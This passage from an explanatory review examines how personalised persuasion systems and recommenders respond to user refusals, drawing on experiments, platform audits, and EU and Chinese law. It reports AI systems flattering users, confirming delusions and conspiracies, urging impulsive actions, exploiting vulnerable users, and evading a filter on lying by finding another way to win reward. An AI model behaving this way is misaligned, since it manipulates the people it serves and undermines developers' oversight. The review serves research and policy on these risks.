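### Which of these systems responded to refusals

Most of the systems in these experiments adapted to something about each person, but few of them adapted to her refusals in a way that the researchers controlled:

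| Experiment | What the system knew about the person | What happened after she resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Dezfouli and colleagues, squares and trust game | Her earlier choices in the game | The adversary changed its rewards or repayments to bring her back, as it had learned to do in training |
| Dezfouli and colleagues, key-pressing task | Nothing | Nothing, because it could not see her responses |
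| *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* | The conversation so far | The model could adapt as it saw fit |
| Akbulut and colleagues | The conversation so far | The model could adapt as it saw fit |
| Rahman and colleagues | Her first ranking and her reasons; in some groups, also her personality, circumstances or values | The chatbot answered briefly and continued through its six stages |
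| Smith and colleagues | The conversation so far | The chatbot had instructions to back off |
| Halimeh and colleagues | The product preferences she had stated | Nothing, because she made a single choice |
| Cox and colleagues | The plan she had just described | Nothing, because the chatbot corrected her only once |

Only the adversaries in the first row had learned from a reward how to respond when someone resisted. The chatbots in the sponsored-book and DeepMind experiments may well have tried a new argument after an objection, but the researchers did not vary whether they did, so the effect is unknown.

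Smith and colleagues come closest to showing how people refuse a persistent chatbot. They classified all 1,927 messages from the people who saw warnings. About 40% of the messages contained no resistance, even though the screen flagged manipulation as it happened. People disputed the chatbot's claims in 28% of the messages and challenged its motives in fewer than 5%. In 127 messages (6.6%), they turned down a specific suggestion outright, as in "I'm good with the paper". The chatbot was instructed to retreat when people resisted and to drop any tactic after three uses, so the experiment cannot show how many of those people would have given in if the chatbot had kept pressing.

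## What is known from systems in use

Researchers chose the chatbot's goal in the experiments, but in a commercial product the company chooses it, and outsiders see only part of the results. Evidence from products in use can address three separate questions: whether users' reactions reward harmful replies (the incentive), whether the system gives such replies (its behaviour), and whether anyone ends up worse off (the harm). The incentive can exist without the behaviour, as when a company has trained its chatbot to avoid flattery that users would reward, and the behaviour may do no harm, as when a chatbot flatters people who take no notice.

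### Approval of conversations that could do harm

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

The researchers call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not truly her own, or her actions do not fit her values. For example, someone who wants to protect a forest might ask an assistant to draft a public comment and send it without noticing that it misstates her position. A transcript rarely reveals what a person values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to it. In a summary of the study, Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

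| Form | A severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user leaves many decisions, in several areas of life, to Claude | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

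The rates varied greatly by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those on software.

A language model did the rating, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard for the severe cases. Moderate cases were five to fifty times as common as severe ones, so mistaking even a few of them for severe would greatly inflate the last column.

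Sharma and colleagues applied the same ratings to more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which the user had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. This pattern held for all three forms and was consistent across topics.

This is evidence of an incentive, because a developer who trained an assistant on these ratings alone would probably reward some of the flagged behaviour, as happened with simulated users. But it does not show that users approved of a conversation because of its questionable part. They rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. For example, someone who asks whether she is right to leave her partner may approve of any warm and detailed reply. Users who rate conversations may also differ from the many who never do.

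Ratings were well below average in some conversations where people seemed to have acted on what Claude told them. For example, some users sent a relative or an ex-partner a message that Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me". However, the researchers identified many of these cases by the regret users expressed, which partly explains the low ratings.

People who had adopted a false belief and appeared to act on it still gave above-average ratings. Asking them for a verdict later would not reveal the false belief while they still held it, and the same is true of Bob, the convert to conspiracy theories.

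### From ratings to training

Any incentive that ratings create affects the assistant only if the developer trains it on those ratings. Developers commonly do this by training a preference model, a program that predicts which reply people would prefer, and then rewarding the assistant for replies that score well.

Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude write 360 conversations designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering replies, and generated 32 replies to each. Choosing the replies that the preference model scored highest made little difference to the share that were disempowering. The model did not strongly favour disempowering replies, although the raw ratings might have led one to expect this, but it did not filter them out either. The program that classified the replies was unreliable, and sometimes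 gave different labels to replies with no apparent difference.

Over the year, moderate and severe cases became more common among the rated conversations, though they stayed below 10%. The increase roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual, and the researchers could not identify its cause. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Or users may have sent less feedback about plain mistakes as the models made fewer of them, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the sample.

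Anthropic emphasises that users asked for the verdicts and scripts and usually accepted them with little resistance. The study is therefore much more informative about agreeable answers than about persistence, and it is not evidence that Claude presses people who refuse.

The researchers found signs that people had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of the December conversations (about 1 in 2,100) and had acted against their values in 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600). Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably a lower bound, because many people who regret following advice never return to say so. In some cases, users ended relationships or prepared public announcements based on conspiracies that Claude had confirmed. But the researchers saw only one conversation at a time and could not check what had happened outside it.

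### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. Its account attributes the behaviour partly to approval ratings.

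OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift towards flattery.

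A simple example shows how changes that are harmless separately can do this. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users give them 0.5 and 0.9. If user approval has weight *w* and the main signal has the rest,

honest reply = 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*

flattering reply = 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The flattering reply wins once *w*, the weight on approval, exceeds one third. If three changes each shift 15% of the weight towards approval, the honest reply stays ahead after any one or two of them, but the flattering reply wins after all three. A team that tested the changes one at a time would therefore miss the problem.

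OpenAI tested the combined model before release. The automated test results generally looked good, though none of the tests required for release measured flattery. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the favourable user data. User approval was thus both part of the training reward and a check on the result, which made the check poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to seek approval. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

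The episode is good evidence of how the model behaved, since OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate the fault. The evidence about the cause is weaker, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also did not measure how many people acted on the model's encouragement.

### Users who want agreement and users who resent it

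People differ in how they respond to flattery. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, all from the second half of 2025. Some users were merely irritated and wanted the chatbot to answer the question. Others tested it, including one person running a start-up who proposed deliberately bad business ideas and reported that ChatGPT supported them all. But people coping with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought out affirming replies and valued them.

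An assistant that adapted to each person's ratings might therefore flatter only the second group, much as the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues learned to encourage harmful urges mainly in vulnerable users. Noshin and colleagues did not observe a system doing this. They found the posts by searching for words related to flattery, so they cannot tell from their data how common each reaction is.

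ChatGPT often ended its replies by offering to do something more, and some users complained that this seemed like an attempt to keep them engaged. One person with health anxiety, who had been asking for statistics on illness, wrote that the offers could make their anxiety spiral worse. Such offers can also be useful, and it is unclear from the complaints why the model makes them.

Longer studies have produced mixed evidence on whether repeated use harms people. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, describe several. In one, three weeks with a flattering assistant affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real social contact. In a four-week trial by Cathy Fang and colleagues, the assigned type of chatbot and conversation had no significant effect on the outcomes measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more did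 worse, but they may have used it more because they were already doing badly. Studies of AI companions found that people felt less lonely for a while after using one.

### What happens after "Not interested"

Video platforms give outsiders a better opportunity to study refusals, because anyone can press "Not interested" and count what the platform recommends next.

In 2022, Mozilla's *Does this button work?* reported an experiment on YouTube with 22,722 volunteers. They installed a browser extension that, as Mozilla explained, added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos and recommendations. When someone pressed it, the extension usually passed the rejection on through one of YouTube's own controls, which Mozilla had assigned at random. Research assistants and a computer model then judged whether later recommendations resembled the rejected videos. The controls prevented this share of the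 unwanted recommendations:

| YouTube control | Prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

One volunteer rejected a YouTube video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch every week and what happened to her bones. Over the next three months, YouTube recommended dozens of videos with nearly identical titles, about people who drank a lava lamp or ate silica gel. It eventually recommended the grandmother video again.

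YouTube objected that Mozilla had not considered how YouTube's systems work. In a statement quoted by 9to5Google, it said that its controls deliberately do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because that might create echo chambers. The dispute is partly about what a refusal means. YouTube treats it as a rejection of one video or channel, whereas the volunteer presumably meant that she had seen enough of the genre. A platform has some reason for the narrower interpretation, since a person who rejects one political video may still want to see others, but this interpretation also keeps more videos available to recommend.

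### How 11% and 88% can both be right

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) audited the same button with automated accounts instead of volunteers and reached a very different figure. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, such as the political left or the alt-right, which led YouTube to recommend more of the same. The account then repeatedly used a single method of refusal. Pressing "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage on average. None of the methods had much effect on the recommendations beside a playing video.

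The two audits measured different things. Mozilla's volunteers rejected whatever annoyed them and otherwise used YouTube as usual, which may have included watching similar videos. The automated accounts rejected a recommendation on the topic whenever one appeared on the homepage, and watched no more videos on it.

Repeated pressing alone could explain much of the gap. If each press removed 11% of the unwanted recommendations that remain, the share left after *n* presses would be 0.89^*n*, or about 12% after 18 presses. YouTube may not work this way, but the calculation shows how a button that has little effect when pressed once can still remove most unwanted recommendations for someone who presses it at every opportunity.

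Many people never press a "Not interested" button. Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 American YouTube users and found that 44% did not know the button existed. Of those who knew, 83% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, and they considered it only modestly effective. On the Chinese video app Kuaishou, about 29% of a sample of 27,000 users gave negative feedback on at least one video during a month, according to *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*. Users in the sample had watched an average of nearly 1,200 videos each.

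### Identical accounts on TikTok

When an audit compares different accounts, any difference in their histories might explain the results. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, avoided this problem on TikTok by cloning an account. They recorded the data that the app sent to TikTok about the account's viewing, altered it to appear to come from a new account, and sent it again. TikTok then personalised the new account's feed as if that account had watched the same videos. The researchers could make several clones and have each respond differently from the same starting point.

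Researchers used TikTok accounts to show interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. Within 200 videos, betting made up 44.5% of the feed of one account that had shown interest in it, compared with 1.5% for an account that had not.

In a test with cooking, some clones went on watching the cooking videos, some skipped them, and some pressed "Not Interested" after watching. The table gives the results for each pair of clones over 400 videos:

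| Response to cooking videos | Cooking videos shown | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Kept watching | 30.5% | |
| Skipped | 16.0% | 47.5% |
| Pressed "Not Interested" | 4.75% | 84.4% |

The last figure was no longer clearly different from that of an account with no interest in cooking. The button had this effect even though the clones had watched each video before rejecting it, and watching alone would have counted as a sign of interest.

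Kaplan and colleagues then ran the experiment five times for each topic. The button did significantly better than skipping in ten of the fifteen runs. They also tested what happens when someone gives in. After 200 videos of refusing, one clone of each kind began to watch the topic again while another carried on refusing. The researchers counted a relapse if the first clone's feed then contained significantly more of the topic:

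| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

In these relapses the account had started watching again, and people do change their minds, so the platform was not quite ignoring a refusal. But the feed cannot distinguish someone who has rediscovered cooking from someone who is trying to stop gambling and has had a bad evening. In both cases it gives more weight to what the person does now than to what they said earlier. Relapses were less than half as common after an explicit refusal as after skipping, so refusing explicitly did offer some protection.

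These accounts were much more consistent than people are. Each had one interest and refused every video that the researchers' software recognised as being on that topic. A real user would also have to find the button, which TikTok places in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video. The results also may not last. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that the findings of such audits are hard to reproduce and soon go out of date.

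The YouTube and TikTok audits also do not test something important for persuasion, which is whether a system repeats a refused offer with a new appeal, as the shop did with the cookbook. They measure only whether a platform keeps offering a kind of video after a user refuses it.

### What outsiders cannot see

A company can answer some of these questions much more easily than an auditor can. *USM* (2024) describes a model for TikTok's recommender that predicts how each user would answer a survey about unpleasant videos, correcting for who tends to reply and what they saw. After TikTok started using the model, reports of videos fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57%, and the share of survey answers calling a video inappropriate by 2.06%. The improvements are small, and only the platform could have detected them, because only it knows how many people press each button and can show different versions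 to different users.

One thing outsiders don't know is what objective a system is built to pursue. Similar videos might return after a user refuses one because the system maximises watch time, because the company has decided not to block topics, or because the refusal feature works badly. The feed would look much the same in each case. The public learned that thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had helped shape the April version of ChatGPT because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

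Li, Jiang and Liu point out that a user sees her conversation with an assistant but may not see the stored profile that guides its replies. They distinguish three ways an assistant can adapt: by using what she said earlier in the conversation, by retrieving stored information about her, or through changes to the model itself. If an assistant tells a customer that an offer ends tonight, it may be reacting to her last message, it may have a record that deadlines work on her, or its training may have taught it to mention deadlines to everyone. She would see the same sentence in all three cases. Kaplan and colleagues could copy an account's history but could not see what TikTok had inferred from it.

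Outsiders also cannot see what would have happened without adaptation. Suppose 30% of customers buy after a shop adapts its messages to them. Adaptation has changed the behaviour of two customers in a hundred if 28% would have bought after ordinary messages, but twenty in a hundred if only 10% would have. To find out, someone has to send ordinary messages to randomly chosen customers and compare how many buy in each group. Detecting the smaller difference reliably would take about 8,000 customers per group, which is easy for a large shop and very hard for anyone else.

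Each study of a real system has part of what such a comparison needs. The cloned TikTok accounts show what the platform would have done after a different response, but no person was watching the videos. The Claude conversations involve real people, some of whom regretted what they did, but nobody knows what they would have done after a different reply. Mozilla's study randomly assigned real people, but it measured what YouTube recommended rather than what happened to the viewers. A company that runs its own trials can combine all of these elements and follow its customers for months afterwards. OpenAI's trial of the April update compared models on real users, but it mainly measured whether people liked the result.

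## Safeguards in design, law and company policy

A company's own trials could show whether its messages pressure people, but only after it has sent them. Safeguards can apply earlier. Suppose the shop has offered its cookbook to the same customer three times, first quoting the famous chef, then telling her that people like her were buying the book, then sending a plain reminder. She clicked "no thanks" each time. The shop's software is about to send her an accurate warning that only four copies remain.

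### Capping the number of messages

In Kaptein and van Halteren's email trial, if two reminders in a row failed, the system sent nothing more until the customer uploaded data from her activity monitor again. Under such a rule, the cookbook customer would not have received even the third message.

The trial cannot show what the limit achieved, because the limit applied to all four groups. It also still allowed many reminders, because each upload reset the count. Customers received about nine on average, and with no more than two in a row, a customer who received nine must have lapsed at least five times. People who received more reminders were slightly less likely to drop out, which the researchers thought was probably because they were committed users who sometimes forgot to upload. The limit may therefore have spared people who had lost interest from further reminders, while still allowing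 them for those who found them useful.

Some evidence suggests that frequent messages are a problem in themselves. Sardianos, Varlamis and colleagues (2020), in *The Emergence of Explainability of Intelligent Systems*, describe an earlier experiment with 47 people in which sending people many energy-saving recommendations had negative effects, as did choosing the recommendations at random. In the StayWell trial, people who received tips answered slightly fewer of the mood requests than those who did not.

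A shop can weaken a cap on messages by letting unrelated activity reset the count. In the fitness service, only an upload, which the reminders were meant to prompt, reset it. If a shop counts any visit to its website as renewed activity, a customer who looks up a train timetable in its travel section restarts the campaign. The cap may also cover emails but not app notifications, or each product may have its own. A cap works best if it covers everything the company sends a customer.

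A cap on messages reduces the number of attempts to persuade a user, but it also gives the system an incentive to use its strongest appeals first. If the system can send only two messages, and appeals to scarcity and guilt work best on most people, it will send those instead of a mild reminder.

### Pausing after a refusal

Sardianos and colleagues built a rule for refusals into a system that helps office workers save energy. Sensors detect, for example, that someone has left a room with the air conditioning on, and the system suggests through the chat app Telegram that she turn it off. It adds a fact about either the environment or money, and learns which kind works better on her. Her response affects both the suggestion and the appeal:

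| Response | What happens to the suggestion | What happens to the appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | The system repeats it at the next opportunity, and may automate it after many acceptances | Gains weight |
| Rejects | The system can pause suggestions for that device for a while | Loses weight |
| Keeps rejecting | The system pauses it permanently, either automatically or once she approves | Loses weight |
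| Ignores | The system pauses it for a few minutes | No change |

This rule could stop the fourth message in the cookbook case, depending on how many rejections count as "keeps rejecting", which the paper does not specify. Its main advantage over the email system's algorithm is that it accounts for the possibility that the user is refusing the request itself, not just the wording.

Nobody has tested whether the rule helps. Sardianos and colleagues evaluated the system with eight people, replaying a week of data from one office. They compared plain suggestions with versions that added a persuasive fact, or a fact and a reason, but did not compare versions with and without the pauses. They report a 19% increase in acceptance when the system used both environmental and financial facts.

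Their main measure, the acceptance rate, would also make pausing look good whether or not it helped anyone. Suppose a worker accepts six of ten suggestions about lights and none of ten about air conditioning, for a rate of 30%. If the system drops air conditioning after three refusals, she accepts six of thirteen, or 46%, although her behavior hasn't changed. A company therefore has a reason to pause if it judges its software by this rate, but may not if it looks at total sales.

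The rule for ignored messages is weaker. The system treats a lack of response as a sign that the person has not noticed the message, and sends another. If it does this every five minutes while the air conditioning stays on for two hours, it could send about 24 messages. This may suit an office worker who is away from her phone, but a shop that copied the rule would send the most messages to customers who had stopped answering.

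If the pause covers only this cookbook, the shop could still send the same customer the scarcity warning about the chef's next one. But a permanent pause may be too broad if she refused only because she wouldn't be paid until Friday. A simple remedy is to let her restart the offers herself, so the shop doesn't have to keep checking whether she has changed her mind.

### Asking why she refused

The shop could ask what the three refusals meant instead of guessing. A short menu might offer "not interested in this book", "not now" and "stop asking me". Only "not now" would give the shop a reason to try again, and it would be a reason to wait rather than to change the appeal.

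The charity conversations that Dutt and colleagues studied suggest that people can answer such a question. But the participants were already talking to someone, and a customer who has just closed a pop-up may not want to fill in another.

Andriella and colleagues see explicit feedback to robots as a way to preserve people's autonomy and make the robots' adaptation more transparent. They also warn that people's answers can contradict one another and change over time, and that nobody knows whether people will stay willing to give them.

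A more serious problem is that the system may use the customer's answer to keep selling to her. If she says that the book is too expensive, a system rewarded for sales learns which objection to overcome, and it may offer a discount and then add that it ends tonight. The insurance agent MERIT already records which concessions have worked on each customer. Asking therefore protects her only if the shop asks once and drops the matter if she says "stop asking me".

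### Learning about books but not about appeals

The shop could also keep using her responses to choose books but discard the record of which appeal accompanied each offer. After she had declined this cookbook three times, it could still recommend a novel instead. But it would have no record that the chef's endorsement and other people's choices had failed to persuade her, so it could not use those failures to choose a scarcity appeal.

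The field trials suggest that a seller would probably lose little by this, since appeals chosen from each person's responses seldom did clearly better than appeals chosen at random. Some users might lose more than the seller. An exercise coach that cannot learn about appeals would keep quoting doctors to John, who is averse to authority, though he could switch off expert advice himself.

This safeguard would still let the shop learn which appeal works best on customers in general. If scarcity messages sell more books overall, everyone will receive them, including people who buy only because they cannot easily resist them. The customer might face as much pressure as before, though it would no longer be designed for her.

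The separation is also hard to enforce in a language model. A company can delete the column an email system keeps for each appeal, but a sales agent that reads its past conversations with a customer can still see how she reacted to each argument. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained learned to treat users differently without storing a profile. Withholding past conversations from the agent would prevent some of this, but the customer would have to explain her needs again every time.

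### Removing an appeal from the menu

If scarcity warnings are the problem, the designer can remove them, either for everyone or for anyone who has already refused. The customer would then not receive the warning about the last four copies, but she might receive something else, such as a personal note from the shop's friendly book expert.

In the experiments with simulated users, when a filter stopped a chatbot from lying about failed bookings, the chatbot learned to talk them out of booking instead. If designers block an appeal without changing the reward, the system is still rewarded for finding another. A list of suspicious phrases is also not enough to identify harmful appeals, because chatbots that used more manipulative cues did not consistently change more minds.

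A ban can also remove useful information. A customer who has been meaning to buy the book would want to know that it is nearly sold out. The shop could show the stock level to every visitor on the product page at all times. She could then look it up, but the software could not select it as a response to her third refusal. The fact-checking used in some sales agents is a better remedy for false stock claims, but it would still let true ones through.

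### Showing the customer her profile

A shop that keeps a persuasion profile could show it to the customer and let her correct or delete it. She might learn that the software rates her as responsive to scarcity appeals, and tell it not to use them.

Kaptein and Eckles pointed out that a shop has little reason to volunteer this information, because disclosure tends to weaken the appeals. In an earlier set of ethical principles, published in 1999, Daniel Berdichevsky and Erik Neuenschwander asked the creators of persuasive technology to disclose their motives, methods and intended outcomes, except where disclosure would significantly undermine an otherwise ethical goal. An exercise coach might claim this exception, but a shop trying to sell more books has a poor case for it.

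Consent raises a similar difficulty, because a person can agree to a system's aim without agreeing to its methods. Someone who joins an exercise programme has agreed to be reminded to exercise, but not necessarily to software that learns which social fears make her do it. A customer's consent to personalised book offers would also not cover the use of her profile by a political party that later bought it. The cookbook customer refused the offer three times, and so has arguably consented to neither the aim nor the methods.

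Andriella and colleagues note that settings chosen by users are potentially more transparent than a system's inferences, but they take effort and put people with little time, technical skill or confidence at a disadvantage. These people may be among those who most need protection. The survey of YouTube users showed that many never find the existing controls. In the sponsored-book experiment, a warning and labels had no clear effect on what people chose. The live warnings tested by Smith and colleagues worked much better, but their information about the chatbot's tactics came from the chatbot's own plan.

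Deleting her profile can even make things worse for the customer, because the software returns to its starting estimates for every appeal and loses any record that she refused. It may then start again with the chef appeal. To avoid this, the shop has to delete what it has inferred about her weaknesses but keep a short record that she does not want the offer.

Privacy measures do not replace such controls. In the email trial, the server that chose the messages identified each customer only by a scrambled code. This protected customers' identities if the data leaked, but the server could still learn which appeals worked on each of them.

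### What the EU's AI Act prohibits

A company can choose to protect its customers through design, or the law can require it to. The EU's AI Act has banned two kinds of manipulation since February 2025. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 5(1)(a) concerns manipulative techniques. A system breaks the rule only if it meets every element:

| Element | The fourth cookbook message |
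|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Doubtful if the stock figure is true, although the shop conceals why it chose this appeal; much clearer if the figure is false |
| The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | Doubtful, because a true figure also informs her |
| The person takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken | Possible, but hard to prove for one customer |
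| The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | Almost certainly not, for the price of a cookbook |

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, whether or not they use a manipulative technique. The ban applies if the aim or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Being easily swayed by scarcity is not one of the listed vulnerabilities. If the customer were deep in debt and the offer were an expensive loan, the vulnerability and the harm would be much easier to establish.

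Under the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, the provider need not have intended the harm, so a company could not excuse itself merely because its software had discovered the tactic by itself. The recitals also provide that common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law do not in themselves count as harmful manipulation. The law firm Goodwin (2025) concludes that chatbots and customer-service assistants face minimal obligations under the Act unless they engage in explicitly manipulative practices.

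The Act thus sets a limit for serious cases but gives little help with small unwanted purchases, even if a system causes many of them. It also requires showing that someone would have decided differently, which depends on evidence that usually only the company has, such as a comparison with randomly chosen customers who received ordinary messages.

### Platform rules and existing consumer law

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to covering pressure. Article 25 bars online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The Act specifically allows the European Commission to issue guidance on repeatedly asking users to make a choice they have already made, especially through pop-ups. Making a fourth offer after three refusals closely resembles this practice,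 even if the stock figure in the offer is accurate.

Yet the rule would probably not apply to the cookbook shop, because it covers online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces where other traders sell, and not shops that sell only their own stock. The rule also excludes practices already covered by EU consumer law or data-protection law, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Since most attempts to sell something to a consumer fall under consumer law, the rule excludes much of the conduct it seems to prohibit.

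The Act's rules on recommender systems have a different gap, because they address how a platform selects and orders what people see. Article 27 requires a platform to explain in its terms and conditions the main parameters its recommender uses and any options for changing them. Article 38 also requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a recommender option that does not rely on profiling. A marketplace could disclose why it recommends a cookbook without disclosing why it mentioned that only four copies were left, and it is unclear whether the option without profiling would have to cover the choice of persuasive appeal.

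Older EU law may help this customer more. The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies to shops of every kind. It treats a false claim about a product's availability as misleading if the claim is likely to affect the decision to buy, and it bans persistent and unwanted solicitations by email or other remote media. In a 2021 case about advertisements placed in email inboxes, the EU's Court of Justice held that solicitations are persistent only if they are frequent and regular enough. Whether four offers count as persistent would depend on how closely they followed one another.

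The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a shopper a more certain remedy. She can object at any time to the use of her data for direct marketing, including profiling for that purpose, and the company must then stop. She can also see her data, have it corrected and, in many cases, have it deleted. But clicking "no thanks" under a recommended cookbook may not count as objecting to all marketing. She has to know the right exists and use it. A shop could make this easier with a "stop asking me" button.

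### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed in November, would close some of these gaps. It would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and would keep the directive's existing prohibitions, including the one on persistent solicitations. The Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on the proposal, and its rules would apply only 12 months after it enters into force.

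Article 10 of the proposal would ban traders from running online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the ban would apply whatever the trader's business model, so it would now cover the cookbook shop. Its threshold is much lower than the AI Act's because it does not require significant harm. An annex lists designs that would be unfair in all circumstances, and the Commission could add to it without a new law.

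A false stock warning is the clearest case of manipulative design. *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the EU's digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, used a claim that "only five" items remain as her example. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) likewise lists false claims that a product is almost sold out among the practices the proposal would ban. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) had objected that a new act would duplicate existing law, which already covers false urgency. This objection is reasonable for false stock warnings, since the directive already treats them as misleading, but the new act would make enforcement easier, including by letting the Commission itself impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

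The true warning is harder to judge. A lawyer for the customer could argue that the shop, after three refusals, chose this appeal because she finds it hard to refuse, and that this is manipulation by design. The shop would answer that it told her a fact. The proposal's specific limits on personalisation do not settle the matter, because they would ban advertising based on profiling only when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or when the advertising uses sensitive data such as health or religion. Neither limit covers an adult's history of refusing cookbooks. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the blog notes that the article on advertising does not include it.

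If the software offered a special discount instead of showing a warning, a separate article would apply. It would forbid profiling-based prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm, but only where the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders would not have to collect extra data to find out.

Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome two changes in the proposed Act that could matter for persuasive systems. It recognises that people can be vulnerable because of their circumstances, not just because they belong to a category such as the elderly. It also makes clear that continuing to use a service counts as a commercial decision, so the rules could cover apps that pressure people to keep using them as well as shops that pressure people to buy. But Sibony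 and colleagues leave open whether the proposal protects consumers well against AI agents and personalised prices.

Critics object most to how much the proposal would require users to do. Adults would be able to turn off features that encourage compulsive use, such as endless scrolling or misleading push notifications, but these features could be on by default. Virkkunen defended this by saying that many adults like some of them, such as the streaks that language and exercise apps use to reward daily practice. Writing for the campaign group European Digital Rights, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the approach leaves too much of the work to users. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament quoted by Ströbele Romero, expects the choice to become another cookie banner.

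Virkkunen's point has some merit, because a default that blocked every streak would frustrate people who want help with a habit. It applies much less to a shop's fourth offer, because the customer has already refused three times.

Domínguez de Olazábal cites an estimate from the Commission's impact assessment that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm a year, including the value of lost time. The estimate covers practices ranging from subscription traps to influencer marketing, so it does not show how much of this benefit would come from restricting persuasion that adapts to each person.

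### China's rules on recommendation algorithms

China regulates recommendation algorithms more directly. Its provisions on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, apply to companies that use these algorithms to provide online services in mainland China, whether or not they are platforms in the EU's sense. Providers must not set up algorithms that induce users to become addicted or spend excessively. They must tell users that they use algorithmic recommendation and publish its basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms. They must also offer either recommendations that do not target personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn off algorithmic recommendation. Users must be able to select or delete the tags that describe them.

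The last of these rules applies more directly to persuasion profiles than the EU's platform rules do. If the shop had tagged the customer with a label such as "responds to scarcity" and used it to choose what to recommend, she should be able to delete that label. She could also switch off the recommendations, and the provider would have to stop them immediately. The ban on inducing excessive spending applies without proof that any one person suffered significant harm, but buying one cookbook would be unlikely to count as excessive.

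The switch can fail in practice. Three people interviewed by Li, Kuo and colleagues turned personalisation off and then went back to it. The switch forced them to choose between useful recommendations and freedom from influence, when they might have preferred to have both. A right to delete tags also does little if the software has no readable tags, as with a language model that has learned its tactics through training. Fines under the provisions run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, which is trivial for a large platform, although China's personal-information law allows much larger ones.

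### Rules that developers set for their models

If the shop uses a language model to write its messages, the model developer's rules also apply. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution each describe how the company wants its models to treat the businesses that build products on them and the people who use those products.

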